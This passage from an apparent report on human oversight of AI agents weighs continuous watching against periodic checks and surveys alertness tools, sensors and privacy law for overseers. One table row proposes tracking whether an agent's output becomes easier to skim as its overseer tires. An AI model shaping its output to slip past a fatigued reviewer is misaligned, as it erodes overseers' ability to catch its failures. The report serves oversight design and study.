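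Several arguments support keeping people on watch. Automatic monitors check for failures their designers expected, but agents can fail in ways nobody listed, so Mitchell and colleagues want people to assess an agent's actions while it works. Small errors can build on one another, and some damage is permanent. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene when something goes wrong. Someone who has followed the work may also understand an alarm faster than someone who hasn't. These arguments are plausible, but no study has shown that people watching agents continuously catch unfamiliar failures that monitors miss.

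Whether a person should watch continuously depends partly on how quickly damage can develop. If an agent can do permanent damage within a second of the first warning sign, a person watching the screen is too slow, and the agent should have to wait for approval before acting. If the damage takes an hour to develop, someone who checks every ten minutes will usually have time to stop it. Continuous watching is useful when a person can react in time but an occasional check would come too late. A safety driver in a test car is in this position, but most people who supervise coding agents probably aren't, provided that an automatic monitor can pause the agent and dangerous commands need approval.

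A company that isn't sure whether overseers need to watch agents continuously could run a trial in a sealed copy of its systems. One group would watch continuously, while another would do other work, check in every ten minutes and respond to alarms. If both groups stopped the same share of planted failures before they caused damage, continuous watching would not be worth the extra staff time.

### Tested tools and untested proposals

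Mitchell and colleagues offer the broadest list of tools for overseers. It covers ways to make people stop and think, choosing which decisions need a person, monitoring overseers' behaviour, training, scheduling and job design. They want companies to combine several tools, preferably including some, such as compulsory breaks and planted errors, that work even when an overseer's judgement has deteriorated.

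The list gives possible tools but does not rank them by how well they work. Much of the evidence for them comes from fields other than AI oversight. The table separates tested tools from proposals, and earlier sections describe some of the tests.

| Tool | What people have tested | What remains unproven for AI overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test events | At one airport, scores predicted results in covert tests. | Whether they keep detection up over a long tour |
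| Breaks | Rest restored detection in the laboratory, but short breaks did not help baggage screeners. | The best length and timing |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Similar techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice in experiments. | Whether people still do it properly after months |
| Questions such as "What would change your mind?" | Researchers have tried similar prompts with people using AI to search and write. | Whether they help anyone catch a rare failure |
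| Tracking review times and approval rates | Researchers have studied how workload and repeated alerts affect doctors' responses. | Whether a change means that an overseer has stopped paying attention |
| Tracking whether overseers ask for more evidence when more is at stake | Nothing yet, as this is a new proposal. | Whether it works at all |
| Tracking whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its overseer tires | Nothing yet, as this is a new proposal. | Whether it works at all |

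Results from the tracking tools are hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that attention may be fading if people review cases faster but approve just as many. But the mammogram readers sped up without catching significantly fewer cancers. Similarly, if an overseer disagrees with an agent less often, the overseer may have stopped thinking or the agent may have improved. Planted events of constant difficulty can separate these explanations, because a careless overseer will miss events that a skilled one still catches.

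Tools that interrupt people can also lose their effect with repetition, as approval prompts do. Asking overseers what evidence would change their mind may make them think at first, but after hundreds of repetitions they may just paste a stock answer. It would be better to keep such questions for a few dangerous actions and to check with planted events whether the questions still have any effect.

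### Alertness tests, sensors and privacy

An employer could also test overseers directly with a three-minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test before each watch. This would identify many people who had slept badly, but not rested people who skim the material they review.

Cameras can measure sleepiness without interrupting the work. In 1998 Dinges and colleagues reported that sleep-deprived volunteers' lapses on the same reaction test closely tracked the share of time their eyes were mostly closed. An eyelid camera is therefore a reasonable tool for night shifts and test cars, but it would be much less useful in a daytime office, where the usual problem is boredom rather than sleepiness.

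Eye trackers show where a person is looking, but people can look at something without noticing it. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer and added a picture of a gorilla to one of the scans. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, and 12 of those had looked straight at it. An eye tracker could show that an overseer never opened the second half of a transcript, but the software that displays the transcript could show that too.

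All of these measurements take away some of the overseers' privacy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also warn that a measure tends to become less useful once people are judged by it. If managers reward slow, careful reading, overseers can leave a transcript open without reading it.

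The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals class fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects drowsiness. Software meant to detect boredom is less clearly outside the ban, and an employer would probably have to rely on the safety exception. Data protection law applies in either case.

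Planted events intrude least on overseers' privacy because they record only how someone handled a piece of work. Reaction tests can be almost as private if only the overseer sees the result and they can swap shifts without giving a reason. Cameras and eye trackers record far more about a person, so employers should reserve them for jobs where a few seconds of inattention could kill someone. Even there, recordings help only if someone reviews them, and Uber's managers rarely did before the crash in Tempe.
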